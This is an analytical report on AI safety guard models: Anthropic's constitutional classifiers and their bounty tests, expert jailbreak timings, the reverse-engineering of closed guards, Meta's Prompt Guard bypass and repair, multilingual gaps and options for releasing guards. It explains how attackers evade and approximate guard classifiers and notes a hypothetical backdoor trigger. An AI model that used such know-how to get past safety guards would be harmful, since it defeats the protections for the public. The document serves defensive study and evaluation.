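Anthropic uses guards called constitutional classifiers to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), training begins with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and the kinds to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude writes many prompts and answers of each kind, and Anthropic adds variations in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from these examples and from a set of harmless questions that help reduce false positives.

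Anthropic first tested a prototype by giving outside testers ten forbidden questions and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so this result is weak evidence about a guard that customers would tolerate.

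The next version was more practical. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Against 10,000 computer-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. People spent about 3,700 hours in total trying. Of the 339 who got past the guard on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, four got past it on all eight, and nobody did so in the first five days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

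These participants had advantages that a criminal would lack. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas someone making a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal service it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them. But the classifiers Anthropic was preparing to deploy that May were smaller and had to produce fewer false positives, and the company warns that they might be easier to break than those in the challenge.

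*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the older design, which judges prompts and answers separately, with three newer ones that judge an answer together with its prompt. The last one also uses a probe, a very small classifier that reads Claude's internal activity. The probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage for a decision. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system increases computation by only about 1%.

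Testers attacked all four designs. An attack counts as a serious weakness in the table if it got answers to at least six of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
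| Judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | One, after 100 hours |
| Judged together, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty programme |
| Two stages with a probe (January 2026) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

The January 2026 version has the best record. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding an attack that produced answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05%, about an eighth of the earlier rate. Artificial Analysis's results for Claude Fable 5 suggest that Anthropic may not have kept false positives that low on every later model, but those results came from benchmark tasks, and that model's filter may cover more subjects.

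The improvement is based on small counts. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds.

Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage design, but that isn't conclusive either, because experts outside the programme did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The one serious weakness in the final version also let an attacker get at least six of the eight answers. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak, in a footnote, as one that works on a majority of the target questions, so this attack might count as one.

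### Why secrecy may not deserve the credit

Anthropic kept all four designs closed, so secrecy can't explain why the last one did better than the first. Changes in the design and the underlying models are more likely reasons. Secrecy could still have made every version harder to break, but none of these tests compared testers who had the weights with testers who didn't.

If attackers take longer to beat Anthropic's closed guard than an open one, differences other than secrecy could be the reason. The guard that McKenzie and colleagues broke was a general-purpose model, whereas Anthropic trained its classifiers specifically as guards, some of them from its Claude Haiku models, and improved them after each round of attacks. Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers on its live service to look for jailbreaks afterwards, and other providers ban accounts.

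The probe makes a comparison even harder because it takes Claude's internal activity as input. Anthropic could publish the probe's weights, but outsiders couldn't run it without Claude's weights.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the work and money that companies put into building and testing them. In its tests, the institute found almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack.

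Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, reported that experts needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. They presumably had the same access to the model in both cases, so secrecy can't explain the thirtyfold difference. The developer had invested more in the biological safeguards. Davies also reported that the time needed to get past the safeguards of recent models from different providers ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

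Davies also said in the talk that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. He was referring to main models, which people can run at home without a guard, not to published guards.

### What outsiders can work out

Attackers can learn about a closed guard's behaviour without its weights, because every answer or refusal reveals some of it. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) approximated the safety behaviour of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 using only the systems' answers in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*. They achieved a rule-matching rate above 0.92 and spent less than $85 on query fees.

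The researchers imitated each service as a whole, and some of its refusals may have come from the main model's own training, so this preprint doesn't show that they copied a guard. The difference may not matter to an attacker, since a harmful request has to get past both the guard and the main model.

A copy that is right most of the time can still be wrong about the few texts that matter to an attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service misses 2 of every 100 harmful texts, and that a copy misses the same 2 plus 8 that the service would block. An attacker who tried only the 10 texts that the copy passes would succeed once in every five attempts on the service, instead of once in fifty. Even a poor copy could help an attacker avoid most of the failed attempts that might lead to a ban.

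An operator who uses a public guard may also find it hard to hide which one. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified from the outside which guard a service was using. The four known candidates were WildGuard and the first three versions of Llama Guard.

The researchers built the test services themselves, and all four guards are open-weight, so the result doesn't suggest that outsiders can read a private guard such as Anthropic's. It matters more to a small company that has downloaded a popular guard and is counting on attackers not knowing which one to practise on.

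### Private jailbreaks, stolen weights and repairs

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic aims to put "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely routes to a weapon, but it doesn't claim that its guard is immune. It assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so its main worry is a universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search. Anthropic expects a highly effective one to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, though this isn't a measured rate. Over a 90-day project, that could still leave 9 to 18 days of access, but the answers would probably be worse than an unguarded model's.

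Private jailbreaks are more relevant to the value of secrecy, because an attacker with a copy of the guard could develop one unseen. Anthropic considers them unlikely, but mainly because many other people are also looking for jailbreaks. The attacker would have to find one well before the testers, the people who post jailbreaks online and the bounty hunters, whom Anthropic pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can start fixing the problem. Anthropic also thinks attackers are unlikely to buy one on the black market, since the seller would have to find buyers who wouldn't report it for the reward, and the buyer would face an extra risk of detection.

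This argument works best when everyone searching has similar access. A thief with the only outside copy of the classifiers could search faster than the bounty hunters and might stay ahead of them for a long time. If Anthropic published the classifiers, the bounty hunters would have the weights too. In this respect, a secret theft would be worse for the defender than publication, although publication would also bring in attackers who could never have stolen the classifiers.

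The report discusses the theft of Claude's weights, but none of the seven threats it lists is theft of the classifiers alone. Anthropic believes its security makes stealing the weights very difficult for the vast majority of attackers. An attacker who could steal either Claude or the classifiers would probably prefer Claude, because they could then run it without a guard.

Anthropic also relies on repairing the guard quickly. It says it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, though a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months. To test quick repairs, it split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date and trained a classifier on automatically generated variations of the earlier half. After this retraining, the success rate of attacks from the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or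 two hours, though deployment could add days.

The repair raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. The test may also overstate how well the method works, because both halves of the data came from the same red-teaming exercise and nobody tried new attacks on the repaired classifier.

Anthropic's arrangement has the advantage that it can repair the guard quickly, but this is because it runs the guard on its own servers, not because it withholds the weights. A developer that had published its guard could replace the copy on its own service just as quickly.

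### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Its trends report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first, using a weakness that was already public. The second took an expert more than seven hours, about one working day, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

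An ordinary expert might need longer than that, because companies have helped the institute with some of its tests. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what British and American government testers received, including the design of the safeguards, documented weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

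According to Anthropic, the scores helped the testers refine their attacks. A real attacker would have seen only the verdicts, so this is some of the best evidence that keeping a guard closed denies attackers useful information. But Anthropic didn't report how a similar team would have done without the scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The testers also lacked full access to the weights, which publication would give attackers.

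In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do the expert's work, the number of suspicious queries may become a more useful measure than expert hours, because the operator can see the queries.

From May 2025 the institute worked with OpenAI to test the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI switched off account bans so that the testing could continue. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which the company used to strengthen the system. Towards the end, the testers could still find universal attacks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably have detected a real attacker and eventually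 led to a ban.

That conclusion comes from OpenAI, whose own safeguards were being tested. OpenAI doesn't give the number of flags, and because bans were switched off, the exercise couldn't show how soon it would have acted. The exercise is still good evidence that attacking a closed guard can attract the provider's attention, whereas practicing on a private copy sets off no flags.

Withholding the weights slows attacks, makes them harder and gives the operator a chance to notice the attacker, but it doesn't make the guard immune. A skilled team may be delayed by only a few hours, so much of the benefit depends on someone reviewing the flags and closing accounts before the attacker finishes. If nobody does this, the attack is still harder, but the operator may learn of the jailbreak only after people have used it.

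## Does publication lead to audits and repairs?

Supporters of publication expect outsiders to find a guard model's flaws, developers to fix them, and operators to install the repaired version. Outsiders do find flaws in published guards, sometimes within days. There is some evidence that developers fix them, including one case where an outsider's report probably led to a repair. Little is known about whether the repaired guards reach the services that run the flawed ones.

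### Running guards on the same texts

*Shieldstral* compares Mistral's guard model with nine others on 13 public text datasets. The table gives F1 scores for six of the ten models, and the overall averages are the ones The Decoder reports. The last three columns cover prompts from two multilingual datasets.

| Guard | Average, all text tests | English prompts | Arabic prompts | Indonesian prompts |
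|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | 84.9 | 91.4 | 77.9 | 55.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (smaller version) | 84.9 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 84.0 | 85.6 | 74.6 | 65.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (NVIDIA) | 83.3 | 88.7 | 83.1 | 77.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 69.1 | 56.9 | 51.5 | 42.8 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 54.7 | 52.0 | 32.3 | 44.7 |

Mistral ran this comparison itself and chose the settings. For Qwen3Guard, it averaged the strict and loose modes, although an operator would use whichever worked better. Qwen3Guard finished less than a point behind Shieldstral, so the averaging may have decided their order. But Mistral also reports that gpt-oss-safeguard beat Shieldstral, 94.1 to 91.3, on Mistral's own set of fine-grained rules. Anyone can download the guards and repeat the tests.

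Guards with the same average score can differ widely on individual languages. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard tie overall, but Shieldstral is 23 points behind on Indonesian prompts, and Mistral's researchers acknowledge that it does badly in Arabic, Indonesian and languages with little training text. Five of the six guards in the table scored lowest on Indonesian, so those prompts may be harder or include a different share of harmful ones, which also affects F1. Comparing different guards on the same language is therefore safer than comparing one guard's scores across languages.

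WildGuard, another guard in the comparison, matched Shieldstral's 91.4 on English prompts but scored 33.5 on Arabic ones. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper from the developers of a rival guard, had already reported this gap, with WildGuard scoring 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic on one of the same two datasets. A guard that never raised a false alarm would score 17.3 if it caught about one harmful prompt in ten. Both teams had a product to promote, but the weakness is more believable because they found it separately.

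Smaller guards may lose more accuracy in languages other than English. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) tested two sizes of Llama Guard 3 on 100 simple harmful prompts in six languages. Judging from the scores, both versions caught 98 of the 100 in English. In Bengali, the 8-billion-parameter version caught 91 and the 1-billion-parameter version only 61. This is a problem for small operators, who are the most likely to need a guard that runs on cheap hardware.

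Testing with a hundred simple prompts can also make a guard look better than it is. *SEALGuard* (2025) tested the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard on 80,601 unsafe prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. The guard stopped only about 45% of them, in English as well as in the other languages. The paper reports that existing guards generally did worse outside English, but this guard's low score was due more to the harder test than to the change of language.

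Much less is known about dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, handle African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models matched human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language texts, and often scored those texts lower. Guards may have a similar bias, since developers build both kinds of model from language models and human judgements, but there seems to be no comparable study of published guards, even though their weights are available to anyone who wants to do one.

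### A test on biology tasks

LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, tested six open guards soon after Mistral released Shieldstral. Its blog post, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, describes 40 legitimate research tasks and 33 red-team tasks that each conceal a biological threat. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the post.

| Guard | Threats caught, of 33 | Legitimate tasks blocked, of 40 |
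|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 | 11 |
| Shieldstral, strictest setting reported | 8 | More than 20 |
| Nemotron | 3 | 5 |

A guard that blocked nothing would judge 40 of the 73 tasks correctly. Llama Guard 4, the best of the six, judged 43 correctly, although it had done badly in Mistral's comparison. Shieldstral had tied for first in that comparison but was close to useless on these tasks. It gave the threats an average score of 0.005 and the legitimate tasks 0.072, both far below its default threshold of 0.5. When LatchBio paired threats with legitimate tasks, Shieldstral gave the threat the higher score only 41% of the time. With so few tasks, the margin of error is roughly 13 points, so Shieldstral may have done no worse than chance.

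The guards' reasons for blocking were also odd. Llama Guard 4 applied its category for indiscriminate weapons 34 times to legitimate research and only 3 times to threats, counting three runs of each task. It labeled most of the threats it caught as "code interpreter abuse", perhaps because they contained scripts or data files. gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning usually addressed whether a task could be misused, but in 84% of its runs on the threats it labeled the task harmless.

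These results warrant caution. The post puts Nemotron's overall accuracy at about 28%, but the catch and refusal rates it gives imply 52%. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, which may be an error. The tasks also included long genetic sequences, which a guard trained on conversations may be unable to interpret. WildGuard sometimes responded to them with repeated words or invented sequences instead of a verdict. LatchBio acknowledges that its tasks differ from what several guards learned to detect. The results show that these guards can't recognise a threat hidden in genetic data, but they are much weaker evidence of how the guards would handle a plainly worded request for a weapon.

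*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a fuller account of the underlying test, supports part of the result. It describes 107 tasks, written by 14 experts, on which LatchBio tested closed AI systems. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, and nearly every system refused routine tasks more often. This is partly because the routine tasks tended to contain words that trigger filters, such as "pathogen", while the red-team tasks had a less obvious purpose. So closed systems make similar mistakes on this material. But this paper also comes from LatchBio, and no independent team seems to have repeated the test of the open guards.

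When a closed system blocked a task, LatchBio could see the block but usually couldn't tell which safeguard was responsible. It could test each open guard separately and read the guard's category or reasoning. Those tests didn't require looking inside the models, so a provider could allow the same test of a closed guard by letting outsiders query it separately from the main model and including the category in each reply.

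### What queries can and can't reveal

Some closed guards have had thorough audits. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw. They found that the services often treated words for social groups, such as "black", as signs of hate speech. All five services missed too much hate speech that avoided slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. The services also blocked too many posts that argued against hate, and too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

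This kind of audit is cheap. At the prices and limits the researchers list, a million queries would cost $400 with Microsoft, and would be free with Jigsaw but take about 12 days. An outsider can therefore find out that a guard treats some groups unfairly without having its weights. However, these services are open to any developer, while a guard built into a chatbot is not, and the chatbot's provider might close the auditor's account.

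A provider can also replace a guard after an audit. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) tested four closed services for fairness and found significant problems with their robustness, meaning small changes to a text could change the verdict. According to the paper, OpenAI may update the tested model, which would change the results. An update that fixed the problem would help users, but outsiders could no longer compare the two versions.

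*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes more basic limits on auditors who can only send queries. They can't study a system's filters separately from the rest of it, which is the problem LatchBio had. Their conclusions also depend on which queries they choose, and a developer that knows the test can correct the answers to those queries without repairing the underlying fault.

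Rare failures are especially hard to find by querying a guard. Suppose someone has secretly trained a guard to pass any text that contains a particular sequence of five words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and five million queries would cover one in 20 trillion. An auditor with access to the weights can use methods other than guessing, but still might not find the trigger.

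The weights can also help researchers explain ordinary errors. Furniturewala and Zubiaga, who traced many of Llama Guard 2's mistakes to one internal component, did similar work on small classifiers they had trained themselves. In one of these, switching off two components raised accuracy on altered texts by 90 percentage points when the texts mentioned Hindus, but by only about 50 when they mentioned Black people. An auditor limited to queries could not have found the components or switched them off, but could have measured the gap between the two groups after someone else did.

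*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include query access, because the answers show how the real system behaves. Someone who studies only the downloadable version of gpt-oss-safeguard learns nothing about the policy a company has given it or what the main model does with the texts it lets through. For a complaint that a service blocks too many posts by Muslims, the best evidence is which posts that service blocks.

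Casper and colleagues want auditors to have deeper access, but they don't ask developers to give it to everyone. David Krueger, one of the co-authors, later warned that publishing gpt-oss-safeguard would help attackers. These positions are compatible because a developer can show auditors the weights without publishing them. The argument for full publication therefore has to be that it brings in people the developer would not have chosen, as happened with Meta's Prompt Guard.

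### Prompt Guard, 2024 to 2025

Meta released Prompt Guard, its small detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, in late July 2024. Within days, Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at the security company Robust Intelligence, found that a simple change to a malicious prompt made the guard classify it as harmless. According to Vumetric's *Meta's AI safety system defeated* (2024), he noticed the flaw while comparing the guard's weights with those of the public Microsoft model Meta had built it from, which he could not have done if the guard had been closed.

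Robust Intelligence's *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier*, published on 29 July 2024, calls the work a preliminary audit. The company examined Prompt Guard because other firms might use it to protect their chatbots. The bypass worked 99.8% of the time, according to SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*. Priyanshu had reported the flaw to Meta and described it on a public page for Llama developers. Meta reportedly acknowledged the flaw and began working on a fix.

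The replacement, Llama Prompt Guard 2, came out in April 2025, according to LLM Reference's *Prompt Guard Models by AI at Meta*. Meta says in *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* that it changed how the guard processes text to resist the family of manipulations that includes Priyanshu's. It also trained the new version on data from red-teaming earlier versions and added a smaller model that needs 75% less computation. Meta doesn't credit Robust Intelligence in its summary of the changes, but one change addresses the weakness Priyanshu reported, so his report probably influenced the repair.

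In Meta's published results, the old guard caught 21.2% of the jailbreaks in a private test and the new one caught 97.5%, with each version's threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless English prompts. Meta had first reported a far higher rate for the old guard, on a different test with more false positives. In a separate test with AI agents, the share of attacks prevented rose from 67.6% to 81.2%.

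None of these figures measures the flaw that Priyanshu found. Meta attributes the large rise in the first test to a new training objective, not to the change in how the guard processes text. A test of both versions for the reported flaw would be more informative, preferably run by someone outside Meta. Hackett and colleagues tested only the original version, and simple text changes got about 70% of prompt injections and 73% of jailbreaks past it.

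A defender found this flaw quickly and announced it, but the repair took about eight months, and anyone could read about the flaw during that time. The OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024) records no actual harm, but it dates from the day of Robust Intelligence's report, too early to show what attackers did with the flaw. A closed guard's operator might have learned of the flaw later, but could also have fixed it before attackers heard about it.

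Priyanshu used Prompt Guard's weights, but he may not have needed them. Hackett and colleagues found that simple changes also worked well against Microsoft's closed guard, which they could only query. The weights may have helped Priyanshu find the flaw sooner, and the public release gave him a reason to look, but someone testing Prompt Guard through a service might have found it too.

### Protect AI's two versions

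Protect AI, a security company, published the first version of its prompt-injection detector in November 2023 and the second in April 2024. Hackett and colleagues tested both. Simple text changes got 77% of prompt injections past the first version and 20% past the second. Automated methods succeeded 95% of the time against the first and 68% against the second. The two versions are the same size and use the same base model, so the improvement didn't come from a larger model.

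The researchers first disclosed their methods to the affected companies in February 2024, two months before Protect AI released the second version of its guard. The disclosure could have prompted the changes, but the researchers don't claim that it did, or that publishing the first version helped. Protect AI may have improved the guard using its own tests. Both versions were open, so there is no closed guard for comparison, and Anthropic's guards improved over several versions while remaining closed.

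The guard could also have started blocking more harmless prompts. Hackett and colleagues used only malicious prompts, so a guard that blocked more of everything would have looked better in their test. And 68% is still a high success rate for an attacker.

### Repairs for other languages

Researchers have also responded to the language gap by building new guards. *CultureGuard* (2025) compares an English guard from NVIDIA with one built on the same base model but trained on several languages. The English guard's F1 averaged 64.22 across languages, and the multilingual guard's averaged 81.69. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard with only 0.5 billion parameters that supports more than 100 languages after training on just 13. It relies on similarities between languages, so training on a widely used one also helps with related ones.

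Open models helped here because researchers could start from an existing model and compare their guard with others. *CultureGuard* left closed systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4o out of one comparison because the services' own filters blocked the test prompts. But a better new guard doesn't help people who still use WildGuard. *OpenGuardrails* reported WildGuard's weakness in Arabic in October 2025, and Mistral's researchers were still comparing their guard with the same unrepaired model in July 2026.

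### Do operators install the repaired guard?

Many people still download the original Prompt Guard, despite Meta's advice to migrate. Hugging Face showed 4,494,080 downloads of it in September 2026. The model's record doesn't include the period this count covers. If it covers a month, as the June count of 897,744 did, monthly downloads had risen fivefold in three months, more than a year after the replacement came out.

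Like the June count, these figures count downloads, not the services using the model. The same record lists about 30 public apps that use the original, and their names suggest that many are demonstrations or student assignments. These apps can't account for millions of downloads, but the list wouldn't include companies running the model on private servers. There is also no matching count for the successor, so the share of users who have switched can't be calculated from these figures.

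The original guard model remains easy to obtain. Microsoft's catalogue of AI models for developers still listed it in June 2026, and Meta's entry there was last updated in July 2024, the month Priyanshu reported the flaw. On Hugging Face, a file that identifies the original weights is also dated July 2024, which suggests Meta released the repair only as a separate model. If so, an operator whose software downloads the original by name would keep getting the flawed version until someone changed the name in the software.

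At least one large provider, Groq, hosts the repaired version for $0.04 per million tokens (*Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*). Groq could install a later repair for all its customers at once, as the operator of a closed guard can. That removes some of the delay, but its customers give up the privacy and control that are among the main reasons for publishing the weights.

Outsiders have also adapted both versions. *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M-vi*, by MinhNghia, adapts Prompt Guard 2 to Vietnamese, which was not among the eight languages for which Meta had reported tests. It scored 99.3% accuracy on its developer's own test, but few people seem to use it, as it had only 43 downloads in a month. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M — GEO Injection*, by Euanyu, adapts the same guard to detect instructions hidden in documents that an AI system retrieves. Supporters of publication hope for improvements like these.

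A guard adapted from another model can also retain the original's flaws. *Prompt Guard 86M tuned* is a version of the original Prompt Guard that its developer trained further on an unnamed dataset. It scored 81% accuracy in the developer's own evaluation, and the documentation sections on intended uses and limitations contain only a note that more information is needed. The further training might have removed the flaw that Priyanshu found, but nothing in the documentation indicates that anyone checked. An operator using this version could miss Meta's advice to migrate, because the model has a different name and publisher.

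## Release options between full publication and secrecy

A developer can publish some parts of a guard model, give the weights only to selected people, or publish one guard model and deploy a different one. The table lists seven options, from most to least open.

| What the developer shares | What attackers gain | What auditors gain | Who is left without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including training data and policy | The whole guard, and a view of what its training left out | They can trace errors back to training examples | Nobody lacks a filter, but operators who run it unchanged are exposed |
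| Weights, but not the training data or policy | A copy to practise on, with some guesswork | They can test the guard but may be unable to explain its errors | As above, though a private policy may help a little |
| One guard, while running another | A stand-in of uncertain quality | They can study only the public guard | The developer's own users have the private guard, but operators of the public one are exposed |
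| Weights, for vetted researchers | Nothing, unless a copy leaks | Full access for those admitted | Operators who would have run the guard |
| Weights, for other developers | Nothing, unless a copy leaks | Nothing, unless a member invites them | Small operators outside the group |
| Method and test results | Help with building a stand-in | They can judge the tests but not repeat them | Operators who can't train a guard |
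| Nothing | Whatever the live service reveals | The same | Everyone except the developer's customers |

The table ranks the options by how much they disclose, which doesn't always match how much they help attackers. Any attacker can read a published paper about a guard's training, while a guard shared among ten companies may never reach an attacker. A developer can also combine options, for example by publishing one guard for small operators and letting chosen researchers test another that it keeps private. The table leaves out query access, although Leibowicz and colleagues argued that unlimited queries can help attackers more than a published design can.

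Publishing a guard's training data could release dangerous information, a risk unrelated to evasion. A guard that must recognise instructions for making a chemical weapon, for example, may have to be trained on similar instructions. But if the developer withholds the data, an auditor who finds that the guard flags harmless posts about one religion can't check whether the people who labelled the examples made the same mistake.

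Giving the weights only to vetted researchers works if none of them leaks a copy. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests two ways of managing this risk for powerful main models. One is to verify researchers and hold them to security standards, as the medical database UK Biobank does. The other is a sandbox, where researchers work with a model without receiving its weights. For a guard model, the sandbox could show researchers scores and internal activity as well as verdicts. The developer would probably see their tests, which would make an audit less independent.

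Neither arrangement protects a clinic or forum that needs its own filter. Sharing a guard among developers reaches more services, much as Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA to approved organisations. Members could also warn each other about new evasions. But if all members run the same guard, an evasion that works on one service will probably work on the others. The largest members might also have little interest in admitting small competitors.

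### OpenAI's public and private guards

When OpenAI announced its public guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, it said that its private guard, Safety Reasoner, helped protect products including GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent, its image generator and the video generator Sora 2. How useful gpt-oss-safeguard is to someone attacking these products depends on how many blind spots it shares with Safety Reasoner.

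Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's Safety Reasoner and gpt-oss-safeguard are closely related. Both read a written policy and reason about it before giving a verdict. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements, and says gpt-oss-safeguard makes "this same approach" available to anyone. Both outperformed GPT-5's reasoning model on OpenAI's internal test with several policies. On ToxicChat, Safety Reasoner was only marginally more accurate than the public gpt-oss-safeguard models.

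Safety Reasoner checks images and video while OpenAI's systems are generating them, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard reads only text. Unless Safety Reasoner works from written descriptions, at least one version of it must differ substantially from gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't identify Safety Reasoner's base model. If it was gpt-oss or a close relative, evasions would probably transfer from gpt-oss-safeguard to Safety Reasoner more often than if OpenAI had started from an unreleased model.

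Accuracy scores don't show how much protection a private guard adds to a public one, because guards with equal scores may miss different texts. If each guard misses 10% of harmful texts and their errors are unrelated, the private guard will catch 90% of those that get past the public one, but it will catch none of them if both guards miss the same texts.

OpenAI could have testers develop evasions on gpt-oss-safeguard and report how many also get past Safety Reasoner, without releasing Safety Reasoner itself. A low figure would support its decision to publish gpt-oss-safeguard. Publishing a high figure would show attackers that they could use the public model to prepare evasions, so OpenAI might prefer to share that result only with regulators or outside evaluators.

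The other layers matter too, but a second classifier doesn't always add a second barrier. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select content on those subjects, then has Safety Reasoner review it. An attacker has to fool only one stage, either by keeping the small classifiers from selecting a harmful text or by getting Safety Reasoner to clear it. The main model must still give a useful answer, and OpenAI may ban the account.

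OpenAI says the small classifiers are like the models in its Moderation API, which outside developers can query, so outsiders have access to a model similar to the one used at each stage. The Moderation API models may not be very useful for evading the first stage, because OpenAI tunes that stage to miss very little and uses it to recognise a subject rather than a violation. In the experiments by Furniturewala and Zubiaga, evasions transferred much better between models trained to detect similar things.

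OpenAI can also change Safety Reasoner's policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Closing a gap in the rules may immediately stop evasions that exploit it, but evasions that confuse the model's reasoning might still work. Attackers who practice on gpt-oss-safeguard are more likely to find the second kind, because they can study its reasoning without knowing OpenAI's policy.

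### How an operator can differ from the public copy

A company that uses gpt-oss-safeguard is easier to attack than OpenAI in one respect, because attackers can download the exact weights it uses. The company can reduce this disadvantage by fine-tuning its copy on private data. The attacker's copy is then only an approximation of the company's model, though perhaps a good one.

The company has to pay for training examples, computing time and careful testing. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users who adapt a model can accidentally weaken its safety training, and that standard tests often miss the damage. That research studied main models, but something similar could happen to a guard. If a shopping site trains its guard mostly on fake reviews, the guard might become worse at recognising threats of violence. The company would need to test for every kind of harm the guard still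 has to block, and repeat the work when it moves to a newer version of the guard.

Adding a second guard can be quicker. This guard can be a general-purpose model, like the best filter McKenzie and colleagues tested, with instructions and examples that the operator keeps private. How much it helps depends on how the operator combines the two guards' outputs. The figures below assume that each guard misses 10% of harmful texts and flags 2% of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated.

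| Arrangement | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts blocked | What an attacker must evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 10% | 2% | That guard |
| Two guards, either can block | 1% | About 4% | Both |
| Second guard reviews only what the first flags | 19% | 0.04% | Either one |

Letting either guard block a text gives the best protection, but it nearly doubles the false positives. It also doubles the computation if both guards require the same amount. Having the second guard review only the texts flagged by the first adds little computation and prevents most false positives, but the system misses more harm than either guard would alone.

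Real guards often fail on the same texts, so the improvement from 10% to 1% is optimistic. Two guards that miss exactly the same texts would still miss 10% together. If both are public, an attacker can use their own copies to search for texts that pass both, so keeping the second guard private should make it more useful.

An operator can also make all refusals look alike, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend, so that they don't reveal which layer acted. The services for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 didn't hide this when the team tested them. The operator can hide it by having the main model write the refusal even when a guard made the decision. If the operator also runs every request through all the stages, the main model has to process requests that would otherwise have been stopped earlier. If those are 2% of all requests, for example, its workload rises by about 2%.

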